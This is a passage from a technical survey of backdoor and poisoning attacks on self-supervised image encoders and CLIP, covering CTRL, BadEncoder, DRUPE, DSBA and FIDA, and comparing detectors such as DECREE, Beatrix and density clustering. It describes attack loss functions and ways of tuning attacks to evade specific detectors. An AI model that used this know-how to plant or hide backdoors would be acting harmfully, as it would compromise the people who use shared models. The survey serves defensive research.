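| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 30.1% | 3.9% |
| | BYOL | 32.1% | 8.7% |
| | MoCo | 28.3% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 53.3% | 18.1% |
| | BYOL | 60.7% | 16.4% |
| | MoCo | 55.7% | 14.3% |

Li and colleagues found that the classifier put most triggered inputs in a single wrong class. The measured accuracies of 14% to 18% on triggered CIFAR-10 images are consistent with this, since accuracy would be 10% if every image received the same label. An attacker who could query the finished classifier might therefore learn which label the trigger produces, though this would help only if that label happened to be useful. These tests changed only the classifier on top of the encoder, so they don't show what full fine-tuning on a new dataset would do.

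A poisoner who knows the downstream task can keep more control. To simulate a mismatch between pretraining and downstream data, Chen and colleagues took the target-class images for Noisy Alignment from outside the pretraining dataset. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet-100, the attack's success rate without the mismatch was 84.8% with MoCo v2 and 97.1% with SimSiam. The rates fell to 77.1% and 84.3% when the images came from other ImageNet classes, 59.0% and 52.1% when they came from STL-10, and 42.9% and 49.8% when they came from CIFAR-10. Such an attacker can't use one poison for every downstream task, and has to guess the task before the victim trains the encoder.

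Changing the weights directly gives the attacker much more reliable control across datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested six pairs of pretraining and downstream datasets, and their optimised invisible trigger made the model predict the attacker's chosen class 99.1% of the time on average. CTRL's trigger, planted by the same general method, averaged 29.3% and ranged from 3.3% to 98.0%.

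## Supervised and contrastive backdoors compared side by side

When a supervised attack from one paper is compared with a contrastive attack from another, either the training or the trigger could have caused the difference. Li and colleagues released a more controlled comparison in December 2023 and presented it at USENIX Security in August 2024. They put the same triggers on images of the same class and trained networks on them with and without labels.

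### The same poison with and without labels

Both kinds of training used ResNet-18, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Both were tested with two triggers, CTRL's faint repeating pattern and a small patch at a random position. The attacker added these only to target-class images, so the supervised versions were clean-label attacks. A third attack, used only in supervised training, generated a different trigger for each image. It worked poorly with correct labels, so Li and colleagues used false ones.

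They trained the supervised networks for 20 passes through the data and the contrastive encoders for 500, so that both would reach similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the supervised networks reached about 82%, ten points lower than in Qi and colleagues' tests. The two clean-label attacks succeeded only 31.5% and 66.7% of the time on these networks, compared with 98.3% for the pattern with SimCLR. Tran and colleagues' defence tended to miss more poison when a network had only partly learned the trigger, so the comparison may understate how much easier supervised poison is to find.

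### What each kind of training has to learn

Li and colleagues write both attacks as the same kind of sum,

L(D) + λL(D*)

where D is the clean data, D* the poisoned data and λ the weight of the poison. The difference is in L. With labels, L measures errors in predicting the label. A network that detects the trigger can label every poisoned aeroplane correctly without using anything else in the picture, and it can learn what aeroplanes look like from the clean ones. Nothing in L requires marked and clean aeroplanes to have similar representations. When the labels are correct, the network could also fit the poisoned images by recognising the aeroplanes, so the argument assumes that the trigger is easier to learn.

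Without labels, the loss L trains the encoder to match two views of one image and, in SimCLR and MoCo, to tell them apart from other images. The encoder can't use the trigger to tell poisoned images apart, because they all carry it, so it has to use the aeroplane as well. According to Li and colleagues, the attack needs the aeroplane to link the poisoned images to the clean target class and the trigger to link them to one another.

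The loss curves fit this account. In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and for some triggers it dropped to almost zero within a few epochs. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at a similar pace on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Part of this difference comes from the loss functions themselves, because a contrastive loss measures how well two views match, not whether the encoder has tied the trigger to a class.

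In another test, Li and colleagues took an encoder that SimCLR had trained on poisoned data and fine-tuned it with a supervised loss, using 50 clean images per class and 50 poisoned ones. The loss on poisoned images again fell much faster. The encoder already responded to the trigger before fine-tuning, which may explain some of the speed.

In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) also found evidence that training on labels separates poisoned representations from clean ones. They blended a faint picture into 20% of the images in a CIFAR-10 training set and gave those images false labels. When they trained the whole network from scratch, spectral signatures detected 97.7% of the poisoned images and Activation Clustering detected 96.9%. When they trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, the rates fell to 11.6% and 0.6%, because the false labels could not change the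 representations. SPECTRE still detected 68.5%, so the blended picture must have shifted the representations somewhat, even though the layers that produced them had never been trained on it.

### Who the neighbours are

To measure entanglement, Li and colleagues took clean target-class images and found each one's k nearest neighbours in a pool of n images from every class and n poisoned images, which they treated as a separate class. The entanglement ratio for a class is the average share of those neighbours that belong to it. Their 2022 measure instead started from triggered images and looked for clean neighbours.

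For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, and roughly the same share came from the target class. That leaves about 38% for the other 99 classes, or an average of less than 0.4% each. In supervised networks, the poisoned share was no higher than that of an unrelated class. Li and colleagues report using n = 800, but CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, so the sample behind the 31% is unclear.

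A high ratio can occur without a backdoor, because the poison consists of target-class images with a mark, and an encoder that ignored the mark would also place a marked aeroplane among clean ones. The supervised result is more surprising, because marked aeroplanes, though correctly labelled, were no more likely than frogs to be neighbours of clean aeroplanes.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much of an image's content survives in its representation once the trigger is present. They used mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about another and grows as they become more closely related. Here the two quantities are the representations X and X′ of an image without and with the trigger. Over N = 2,000 such pairs, the estimate is

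I(X; X′) = ψ(k) − 1/k − ⟨ψ(n) + ψ(n′)⟩ + ψ(N)

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers, and the angle brackets denote an average. The method finds each pair's k = 5 nearest pairs, then counts the points within the same range in X alone (n) and in X′ alone (n′). Low counts mean that images close together without the trigger are also close together with it. If both counts are 5, the estimate is 5.9. If both are about 86, it is roughly zero.

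As the trigger grew stronger, the supervised attack's success rate rose to around 100% and stayed there, while mutual information quickly fell to its minimum. The contrastive attack's success rate and its share of poisoned neighbours rose and then fell, as in the earlier tests of CTRL, while mutual information declined gradually. These results are good evidence for the two-link account, because only the attack that used labels kept working when the representation retained little information about the image.

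In another test, Li and colleagues cut the SimCLR encoder short at four depths and trained a classifier on each version. From the shallowest cut to the deepest, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% and the attack success rate rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. They conclude that the encoder extracts the trigger and the ordinary content together. But a classifier trained on clean images responds to the trigger only once the trigger's features resemble those of the target class, so the test can't show at what depth the encoder first detects the trigger.

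### Supervised defences on contrastive poison

Li and colleagues then tried seven defences designed for labelled data. The table covers the four with directly comparable figures. All the figures come from CIFAR-10, and most of the contrastive ones come from SimCLR. Except those for Neural Cleanse, they show the share of poisoned or triggered images each defence detected.

| Defence and setting | Trigger | Supervised | Contrastive |
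|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, 1% of data isolated | Pattern | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| | Patch | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, 5% isolated | Pattern | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| | Patch | 99.6% | 24.3% |
| SCAn, 0.5% false alarms | Pattern | 63.0% | 28.0% |
| | Patch | 51.5% | 28.4% |
| SCAn, 2% false alarms | Pattern | 68.0% | 28.0% |
| | Patch | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly index (alarm above 2) | Pattern | 1.47 | 0.72 |
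| | Patch | 4.57 | 1.09 |
| STRIP, 2% false alarms | Patch, correct labels | 5.9% | – |
| | Patch, false labels | 59.8% | – |
| | Patch, no labels | – | 1.5% |

In Anti-Backdoor Learning, the defender isolates the examples whose loss drops fastest early in training, then trains the network to do badly on them and well on the rest. At 1% isolation, the method found almost none of the contrastive poison. Li and colleagues attribute the better results at higher isolation rates mainly to the low poison rate. But at 5% isolation the method caught 39.6% of the poisoned images, while random selection would have caught about 5%. The loss therefore still helped identify poisoned images, though about 300 of the 500 would have remained in the data.

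Activation Clustering needs class labels, so Li and colleagues supplied them. The method failed at its first step because the target class had a lower silhouette score than some clean classes.

The SCAn analysis used 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images, a far higher share of poisoned images than in the training data. Allowing more false alarms did not improve detection of the contrastive pattern. For the patch, it narrowed the detection gap between supervised and contrastive training from 23 percentage points to 9. At 2% false alarms, SCAn found more of the contrastive patch images than of the supervised pattern images, so the trigger mattered as well as the training. In their 2022 paper on CTRL, Li and colleagues reported 97.0% detection for a supervised patch at all three false-alarm limits. They don't explain why the later figures are lower. One possibility is that the earlier attack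 used false labels, which would have forced the network to rely more on the patch.

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. The defender ranks neurons by their average activation on clean data and removes the least active. Removing about 240 neurons from the supervised network's last hidden layer cut the attack success rate to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoders, attack success and accuracy fell together, and stopping the attack required removing nearly every neuron in the layer.

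For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign images from all other classes to it. A class that needs an unusually small change is suspect, and the anomaly index measures how unusual that change is. The method detected the patch trigger under supervised training but not under contrastive training. It missed the pattern trigger under both, since the supervised score of 1.47 is also below the alarm threshold. Only the patch result therefore suggests that contrastive training made the backdoor harder to detect.

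STRIP tests inputs to a deployed classifier. The defender overlays other images on the input and records the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability given to each class. If a trigger dominates, the prediction stays the same whatever the overlay, and entropy is low. STRIP did no better than chance against either contrastive trigger. The supervised results point to a reason other than the entanglement Li and colleagues suggest. STRIP found 59.8% of the patch images when the labels were false and 5.9% when they were correct. Most of its advantage in the supervised setting evidently came from the false labels, which a contrastive attack never has.

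Decoupled training, the defence by Huang and colleagues, relies on poisoned images having false labels that disagree with their neighbours' labels, as does the method in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022). An aeroplane image that carries the trigger and is labelled "aeroplane" has no such conflict. In Li and colleagues' test, the classifier was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean target-class images, and its confidence varied less across the poisoned ones.

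### One feature-based detector that worked

Pan and colleagues tested CTRL themselves on CIFAR-10, using SimCLR and a 1% poison rate. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 81.4% of the time.

| Defence | Poison found | Clean images flagged | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 1.2% | 1.5% | 81.3% |
| SPECTRE | 0.4% | 1.5% | 81.4% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 20.2% | 1.3% | 46.6% |
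| Activation Clustering | 36.8% | 21.3% | 36.5% |
| Beatrix | 73.4% | 2.8% | 16.8% |

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE did slightly worse than random selection. Beatrix did much better. It computes Gram matrices, which contain the products of pairs of features, and compares them with those of clean images. It can therefore flag an unusual combination of features even when each feature alone looks normal.

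In the same study, Beatrix detected less than 3% of the poisoned images from two patch attacks, but those attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, so the encoder had presumably learned little about the patches. When Chen and colleagues tested Beatrix on CIFAR-10 in 2025, it detected 66% of the poisoned images from a far more successful patch attack and 96% of those from Noisy Alignment. The claim that representation-based defences fail against contrastive backdoors is therefore too broad.

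### A dense clump among the clean images

Another signal Li and colleagues noticed in their data was that triggered images were much closer to one another in the SimCLR encoder's latent space than the images of any clean class were. On a scale that sets the smallest average distance to 0, triggered images scored 0.0 and every clean class scored at least 0.56.

Poisoned images can be entangled with clean ones and still be easy to find. Suppose 101 clean target-class images lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, ..., 100, and ten poisoned images lie within 0.1 of 50.5. The 20 nearest neighbours of the clean image at 45 include all ten poisoned images, so the poisoned share is 50%. The average positions of the two groups are almost identical. Spectral signatures would give the poisoned images some of the lowest scores, because they lie close to the class average, and would discard clean images from the ends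 of the line instead. Activation Clustering would cut the line near the middle. But the distances between neighbours reveal the poison, because each poisoned image has nine others within 0.3 and no clean image has any neighbour that close.

In such a case, poisoned and clean images can be separated by density, but not by their averages or by splitting the class into two clusters. The neighbour measure also depends on which images it starts from, because clean images have a mixture of neighbours, whereas the nearest neighbours of a poisoned image are all poisoned. Real latent spaces have hundreds of dimensions and are less tidy, but a compact poisoned group inside the clean cloud would explain why spectral signatures and SPECTRE failed in Pan and colleagues' test, and why the classifier's confidence varied so little across poisoned images.

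To exploit this signal, Li and colleagues trained an encoder on the suspect data, clustered the representations by density, removed the densest clusters and trained again. This needs no labels. One of their clustering methods, DBSCAN, finds points that have a minimum number of points within a set distance and joins neighbouring ones into clusters. They fixed the distance and tried two values for the minimum number of points.

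| Poison rate | Minimum number | Poison removed | Poisoned images left | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | about 17 | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | about 100 | 0.4% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | about 30 | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | about 55 | 0.4% | 59.8% |

The lower minimum brought the attack's success rate close to the 10% expected by chance, but it also discarded about 5,000 clean images, as many as a whole class. The higher minimum kept nearly all the clean data but left enough poison for the attack to work. At the 5% poison rate, removing 97.8% of the poison still left a success rate of 59.8%.

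OPTICS, a related method that is less sensitive to its settings, avoided this trade-off. At a 1% poison rate, it found 99.6% of the poisoned images and flagged no clean ones. Removing the flagged images would leave about two poisoned images in the data. OPTICS took an hour and a half, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN.

These results come only from SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The defender also has to train the encoder twice, because the clump forms as the encoder learns the trigger. An ordinary network may not work as a substitute. *DSBA* (2026) describes a test in which a classifier built on a pretrained ResNet-18 could not distinguish CTRL's images from augmented ones. Training twice takes little compute on CIFAR-10 but would take a lot for a large pretrained model.

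### Pruning by sensitivity instead of activity

For poison that gets past the filter, Li and colleagues tried a pruning method that doesn't measure activity on clean images. It works channel by channel, where a channel is one of the parallel feature detectors in a layer. For a channel F, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest C for which

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖

holds for all inputs x and y. A channel with a large constant can react strongly to a small change, such as a faint trigger. The defender calculates an upper bound on C from the weights alone and removes every channel whose bound exceeds μ + uσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the bounds in that layer. The defender chooses u.

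With u = 2.4, the contrastive attack's success rate fell to 14.3% and accuracy was 80.4%. Values of u between 2.2 and 3.0 worked, a much narrower range than the 1.8 to 6.5 that worked against the supervised attack. Li and colleagues call the method data-free, but they needed labelled images to choose u, because they measured accuracy at many settings and found where the curve bends. Pruning also repaired the model that DBSCAN had left with a 43.8% attack success rate. That rate fell to 12.6%, while accuracy fell from 81.8% to about 79.6%.

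### Could an attacker avoid the clump?

Li and colleagues did not test their density filter against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might try to scatter the triggered images by using weaker or more varied triggers, as Qi and colleagues did with labelled data. The two-link account suggests that this would weaken the attack, because the attack relies on the trigger to connect the poisoned images to one another.

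Chen and colleagues' analysis of strong attacks supports the same conclusion. Making triggered images more similar to the target removes what distinguishes one triggered panda image from another, so they end up close together. Chen and colleagues observed this collapse during training. However, the argument assumes that the attack pulls each triggered image towards the same point, and a target class covers a region of latent space.

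Tao, Wang and colleagues took advantage of that in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*. Their attack, DRUPE, spreads triggered images across the target class's region and keeps them about as dissimilar from one another as clean images are, yet it still succeeds nearly every time. A backdoor in an encoder therefore doesn't require tight clustering. But DRUPE's attacker controls the encoder's training and can penalise clustering directly, which a poisoner who only contributes images can't do. Tao and colleagues tested DRUPE against detectors including Beatrix, which it evaded, but not against OPTICS or DBSCAN. Neither study therefore shows whether a poisoner could defeat a density filter and still have a working backdoor.

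## A tampered encoder offered for download

An attacker who publishes an encoder can directly control where it places triggered images in latent space. BadEncoder, the 2021 attack by Jia and colleagues, retrains a clean, already trained encoder on a set of unlabelled images called the shadow dataset. The retraining continues until triggered images have nearly the same representation as a picture the attacker has chosen, called the reference input.

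### How BadEncoder plants the backdoor

Let f be the clean encoder, f′ the altered one, r the reference input and x ⊕ e a shadow image x with the trigger e added. With a single reference, the attacker minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

L₀ = −average of s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r))

L₁ = −s(f′(r), f(r))

L₂ = −average of s(f′(x), f(x))

Here s is cosine similarity, the averages run over the shadow dataset, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ were both 1 in the main tests. L₀ pulls the embeddings of triggered images towards the reference's embedding. L₁ keeps the reference's embedding close to the one the clean encoder produced, and L₂ does the same for ordinary images.

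Suppose the reference is a photograph of a truck. A downstream user runs clean, correctly labelled photographs through f′ and trains a classifier g on the vectors. L₂ keeps these vectors close to those the clean encoder would have produced, so g learns an ordinary region for trucks, and L₁ should keep the reference's vector in that region. The vector of a triggered ship photograph is almost the same as the reference's and retains little information about the ship, so g labels that photograph a truck too.

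Jia and colleagues tested six pairs of pretraining and downstream datasets. GTSRB contains road signs and SVHN contains house numbers. The table gives the share of triggered images that the classifier assigned to the target class.

| Pretraining data | Downstream data | Clean encoder | BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.38% | 99.73% |
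| STL-10 | GTSRB | 1.67% | 95.04% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 46.11% | 97.64% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 12.30% | 98.51% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the high SVHN baselines to the target digit being the most common one. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most about 0.7 points on the other three datasets. On SVHN it rose by 8.5 to 10.8 points, which would be unlikely to make a user distrust the encoder. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training gave the encoder better features for SVHN, whose images often contain distracting digits beside the main one.

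They also removed each term in turn, with STL-10 as the downstream task.

| Term removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| L₀ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| L₁ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| L₂ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

L₂ is meant to preserve accuracy, but the attack needs it as much as L₀. Without L₂, the downstream classifier was so inaccurate that it no longer classified the reference input as a truck.

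### The choice of reference picture

Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks from the internet as references. The attack succeeded 99.73% of the time with one, 11.64% with another and 0.23% with the third. The downstream classifier recognised only the first as a truck. With the other two, triggered images presumably still moved to the reference in latent space, but the classifier gave that region a different label. The 0.23% rate is far below the 10% expected by chance, which suggests that nearly all the triggered images moved to a wrong class.

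When the attacker used all three pictures, the success rate was 99.24%, so one recognisable picture was enough. The main results assume the attacker has such a picture. An attacker without the downstream data can't be sure of having one, but can use several pictures or test them on a classifier they have built themselves.

The choice of shadow dataset matters less. Replacing 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images with 10,000 photographs of food lowered the attack's success rate from 99.55% to 98.15% on STL-10, from 98.19% to 93.27% on GTSRB, and from 98.30% to 84.80% on SVHN.

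### Several tasks at once, and two public encoders

One altered encoder can carry backdoors for several downstream tasks. Jia and colleagues gave a single encoder three triggers, one each for GTSRB, SVHN and STL-10, and each trigger had its own reference. The attacks succeeded 93.35%, 100% and 100% of the time, respectively, and no classifier lost more than 0.4 points of clean accuracy.

They also altered CLIP's image encoder and an encoder that Google had pretrained on ImageNet. Success rates on the same three tasks ranged from 98.9% to 99.99%. They had no access to CLIP's pretraining data, so they used CIFAR-10 images instead.

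CLIP also allows zero-shot classification, without training a downstream classifier. The user compares an image's vector with the vectors of captions such as "A photo of a truck" and picks the closest caption. On STL-10, the backdoor succeeded 99.96% of the time in this setting, while accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.8%. The 100% success rate on SVHN is much weaker evidence, because the clean zero-shot classifier was only 11.7% accurate and already put 53.6% of triggered images in the target class.

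None of the defences Jia and colleagues tried was adequate. Neural Cleanse gave the downstream classifiers anomaly scores of 1.25 to 1.94, below its detection threshold of 2. MNTD, which trains one model to tell clean models from backdoored ones, was right 50% of the time on twenty downstream classifiers and 52% on six encoders. PatchGuard, which limits the influence of any small region of the image, cut the attack's success rate to between 46% and 60%, but the accuracy it could guarantee against a patch was zero.

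### Detecting an encoder by its crowded representations

A more basic weakness of inspecting downstream classifiers is that it can miss a tampered encoder when the user's task lacks the attacker's target class. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) built three classifiers on one encoder altered by BadEncoder, whose target was the digit "one". Neural Cleanse flagged the classifier for house numbers, with a score of 2.18, but not those for objects (1.23) or road signs (1.49), which had no class for that digit. In a further test where the target class was present, Neural Cleanse missed only one encoder, so Jia and colleagues' negative result doesn't hold generally.

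Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, examines the encoder without any classifier or labels. It exploits a side effect of L₀, which is that the backdoored encoder gives very similar representations to all images containing the trigger. Among 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, the average similarity between two representations was 0.22 with a clean encoder and 0.24 with a backdoored one. Adding the trigger to the images raised it to 0.29 with the clean encoder and 0.99 with the backdoored one.

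Some crowding is unavoidable if every triggered image moves towards the same reference point. When representations are vectors of length one, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of triggered images equals the squared length of their mean vector. If the images' average similarity to the reference is s, their mean vector has a component of s along the reference, so the average similarity over pairs is at least s². For example, if s is 0.9, the average over pairs is at least 0.81.

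DECREE searches for the smallest patch that gives arbitrary images an average similarity above 0.99. Its score is

‖m‖₁ / ‖x̂‖₁

where m is a mask recording how strongly the patch replaces each pixel, x̂ is the input with the largest possible norm, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. A score below 0.1 counts as a backdoor. In a clean encoder, where no such crowded region is close at hand, the patch has to cover much more of the image.

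The method detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions instead of a picture. A search took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders and also worked with images from a dataset other than the pretraining data.

The backdoors in the image-target encoders were strong, since Feng and colleagues kept only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Backdoors in encoders trained on poisoned data were harder to detect. DECREE detected the 2022 composite-image attack, with a score of 0.08, but missed CTRL and the patch attack by Saha and colleagues, both at about 0.23. Feng and colleagues attributed the patch result to an attack success rate below 10%, and the CTRL result to a trigger that covers the whole image. Li and colleagues found that CTRL's triggered images do form a dense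 group, so DECREE can miss such a group when no small patch moves images into it.

Feng and colleagues then added a penalty to BadEncoder for similarity among triggered images.

| Weight of the penalty | Clean accuracy | Attack success | DECREE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.22% | 99.73% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 72.95% | 93.60% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 72.48% | 69.90% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 72.08% | 31.00% | 0.276 |

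They conclude that an attacker can hardly evade DECREE while keeping a high success rate. The table does not rule this out, because a weight between 0.5 and 1 might bring the score just above 0.1 with a success rate well above 70%. The penalty is also a crude way to spread images out, since it pushes them apart while L₀ pulls them all to the same place.

### Spreading triggered images over the target class

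Tao and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DECREE, removed that conflict in DRUPE by using several references from the target class. The attacker keeps these references apart and pulls each triggered image towards the nearest one.

Suppose three references have a similarity of 0.3 to one another, and each attracts a third of the triggered images. Each image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own reference. If the remaining differences cancel out, the average similarity among all triggered images is 0.81 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.3), or about 0.43, compared with 0.81 for a single reference. The classifier still gives every image the target label, provided it recognises all three references.

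DRUPE also trains the encoder to make its embeddings of triggered images, as a group, resemble those of clean images. Tao and colleagues measure the remaining difference with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both groups onto many random lines and measures how far the points of one group would have to move to match the other. They divide the result by the spread of the clean embeddings.

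The table compares DRUPE with BadEncoder and with two attacks on ordinary classifiers, WB and AdvEmbed, which were adapted to encoders. All the encoders were pretrained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give each detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and backdoored cases, so 50% is chance. Beatrix classified individual images, and DECREE classified whole encoders, ten clean and ten backdoored.

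| Attack | Attack success | Similarity among triggered images | Distance from clean images | Beatrix | DECREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.31% | 0.99 | 12.95 | 96.95% | 100% |
| WB | 98.55% | 0.97 | 1.98 | 53.20% | 100% |
| AdvEmbed | 94.88% | 0.98 | 2.67 | 47.40% | 100% |
| DRUPE | 97.22% | 0.34 | 0.92 | 51.65% | 50% |

WB and AdvEmbed moved the triggered images much closer to the clean ones, which was enough to defeat Beatrix. But the triggered images were still tightly clustered, so DECREE detected every encoder. Only DRUPE removed both signals. Its attacks succeeded 97.65% of the time on average over nine pairs of datasets, compared with 99.01% for BadEncoder, and clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower.

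DRUPE's triggered images may still cluster around the individual references. Tao and colleagues consider a defender who needs 15 images that all go to the same one of three references. The chance that a random choice works is (1/3)¹⁴, or about 2 in 10 million. Their test suggests that this estimate is too pessimistic, because DECREE detected nine of ten DRUPE encoders when only 80% of the images came from one such group. The chance that at least 12 of 15 random images share a reference is about 1 in 1,200. At 15 to 20 seconds each, 1,200 searches would take roughly six hours. Tao and colleagues did not test this approach. Running so many searches might also turn up small patches in clean encoders. When they tried to find the groups by clustering clean images, DECREE's accuracy rose only to 60%.

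BARBIE's partial success against DRUPE is further evidence that the attack leaves a signal, but in the classifier's decisions rather than in the distances DRUPE was trained to reduce.

Full fine-tuning weakened DRUPE considerably. On STL-10, the success rate fell from 96.72% with a frozen encoder to 48.55%, still almost five times chance, when Tao and colleagues retrained the whole model. Clean accuracy rose from 74.43% to 76.18%. They argue that few users have the resources to retrain very large encoders, and zero-shot classification involves no retraining. Against CLIP's zero-shot classifier, DRUPE succeeded 91.37% of the time and again evaded DECREE.

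### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

The successful triggers up to this point were visible patches. Feng and colleagues used BadEncoder's method with two subtler triggers, a slight warping of the image and a faint pattern that varied by image. Both attacks succeeded about 10% of the time, no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues report that their 2025 invisible trigger, which avoids the overlap with augmentations, strongly resists existing defences.

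*DSBA*, from March 2026, combines invisible triggers with an attempt to match the distribution of clean representations. A second network, trained alternately with the encoder, generates a different faint trigger for each image. Across nine pairs of datasets, the attack succeeded 93.14% to 99.67% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed within three percentage points of a clean encoder's.

*DSBA* reports tests against five methods: DECREE, Neural Cleanse, Beatrix, STRIP and GradCAM, which maps the parts of an image that influence a prediction. DECREE's scores for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 were between 0.15 and 0.36, all on the clean side of the threshold. Beatrix detected 4 of 497 triggered images on STL-10. STRIP's entropies for clean and triggered images overlapped almost completely, and the GradCAM maps looked alike.

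The paper also claims that the attack breaks latent separability, but the evidence for this is weaker. It is mainly a plot in which PCA, a method that keeps the directions of greatest variance, reduces the representations to two dimensions. Clean and triggered images form one cloud there, but groups that overlap in two dimensions can be far apart in the other several hundred. DSBA also pulls the representations of triggered images towards the average of a few references. By the s² bound, the better this works, the more alike those representations must become, but the paper doesn't report how similar they are. As with CTRL, DECREE may have failed only because it looks for one small patch that works on every image. Removing the distribution-matching term barely changed the success rate (99.51% instead of 99.67%), but the ablation didn't include the detectors, so it is unknown how much the term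 helps to evade them.

*FIDA*, from August 2026, attacks encoders of face images and targets a different cue, the stability of the output. Several detectors add noise to an input or overlay other images on it, and treat an unusually stable output as a sign of a trigger. FIDA's triggers are plausible changes to a face, such as thicker eyebrows. It keeps BadEncoder's three terms and adds a fourth, which trains the representation of a triggered face to change when noise is added. With encoders pretrained on one face dataset, the attack succeeded at least 99.1% of the time on race, emotion and age classification. Without the fourth term, SymND, a noise-based detector for face encoders, cut the success rate on race from 99.65% to 1.20%. SymND had no effect when the fourth term was included.

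The other results in *FIDA* are more mixed:

| Detector | Result against FIDA |
|---|---|
| STRIP and STRIP-CL | No effect on attack success |
| ASSET | Detected 0.08% of triggered images |
| DECREE | Score of 0.11, just above the 0.1 threshold |
| DeDe, which reconstructs images from their representations | Detected 30.6% of triggered images at 5% false alarms |
| BARBIE | Raised an alarm in every case, but also for 53% to 57% of clean encoder profiles |

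DECREE would have flagged this encoder with a slightly higher threshold, but it might also have flagged some clean ones. DeDe's 30.6% is well above the 5% expected by chance, so the representations of triggered faces still differ from those of clean faces. FIDA hides the stability that one family of detectors relies on, but it doesn't make the two groups indistinguishable.

The same paper re-runs DRUPE on faces. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time, but clean accuracy was 65.6%, against 76.3% for a clean encoder. The small loss of accuracy that Tao and colleagues reported therefore doesn't hold for every kind of image, and a drop of more than ten points could itself make a user suspicious.

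### The attacker's advantages over a data poisoner

Li and colleagues assume that CTRL's attacker releases the poisoned images once and can't adjust them if the victim changes an augmentation. CTRL nearly fails under blurring, for example. An attacker who alters an encoder's weights can measure the result, try another reference image and train against a known detector before publishing the encoder.

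An attacker who alters an encoder's weights also needs to know much less about the target class than one who poisons its training data. The success rate of Noisy Alignment, the poisoning attack by Chen and colleagues, roughly halved when the target-class pictures came from CIFAR-10 instead of the pretraining data. BadEncoder, which alters the weights, needs one picture that the downstream classifier recognises, and the other images it uses can be photographs of food.

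A poisoner can distribute a backdoored encoder more easily than a tamperer, because it comes from the organisation that trained it, which users may have good reason to trust. A tamperer has to be that organisation or persuade people to download a modified copy. If the provider is honest and its original file is available, a user can detect a modified copy by comparing the two files, without examining the latent space.

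## Poisoned image–text pairs and CLIP

Comparing a copy of CLIP with the original file can expose later changes, but not a backdoor that the original model learned from poisoned training data. CLIP's training data consists of images and captions from the web, so an attacker can give an image a false meaning by adding a trigger to it and pairing it with a false caption.

### A caption in place of a false label

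CLIP trains two encoders, one for images and one for text, whose vectors share a latent space. The contrastive loss is much like SimCLR's, except that an image and its caption form the positive pair. Zero-shot classification picks the class whose caption is closest to the image in that space.

An attacker can put the trigger on a photograph of a dog and pair it with a caption about bananas. Training then pulls the image and caption vectors together. If the attacker does this with many unrelated photographs, the trigger is the only thing in them that predicts the caption, so the image encoder learns to associate it with bananas. The attacker can use any pictures for this, whereas poisoning image-only training usually requires pictures of the target class.

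Unlike a fixed label, a caption has a vector that training can change. The model could fit a poisoned pair by changing only the caption's vector, and the trigger would then have little effect. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions that mention the target, so that changing the vectors of the triggered images is simpler for the model than changing those of all the captions.

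### Three hundred pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of about 3 million captioned web images. When they poisoned 0.01% of it, or 300 pairs, the backdoor attack succeeded 50% of the time in zero-shot classification, with no significant loss of clean accuracy. The patch attack by Saha and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of a much smaller dataset.

A simpler attack needs no trigger and makes the model misclassify one picture chosen in advance. It required even fewer poisoned pairs. With three in CC3M, the model gave the picture the attacker's label, out of a thousand possible labels, 40% of the time. With 15 in a set of 15 million pairs, the rate was 20%.

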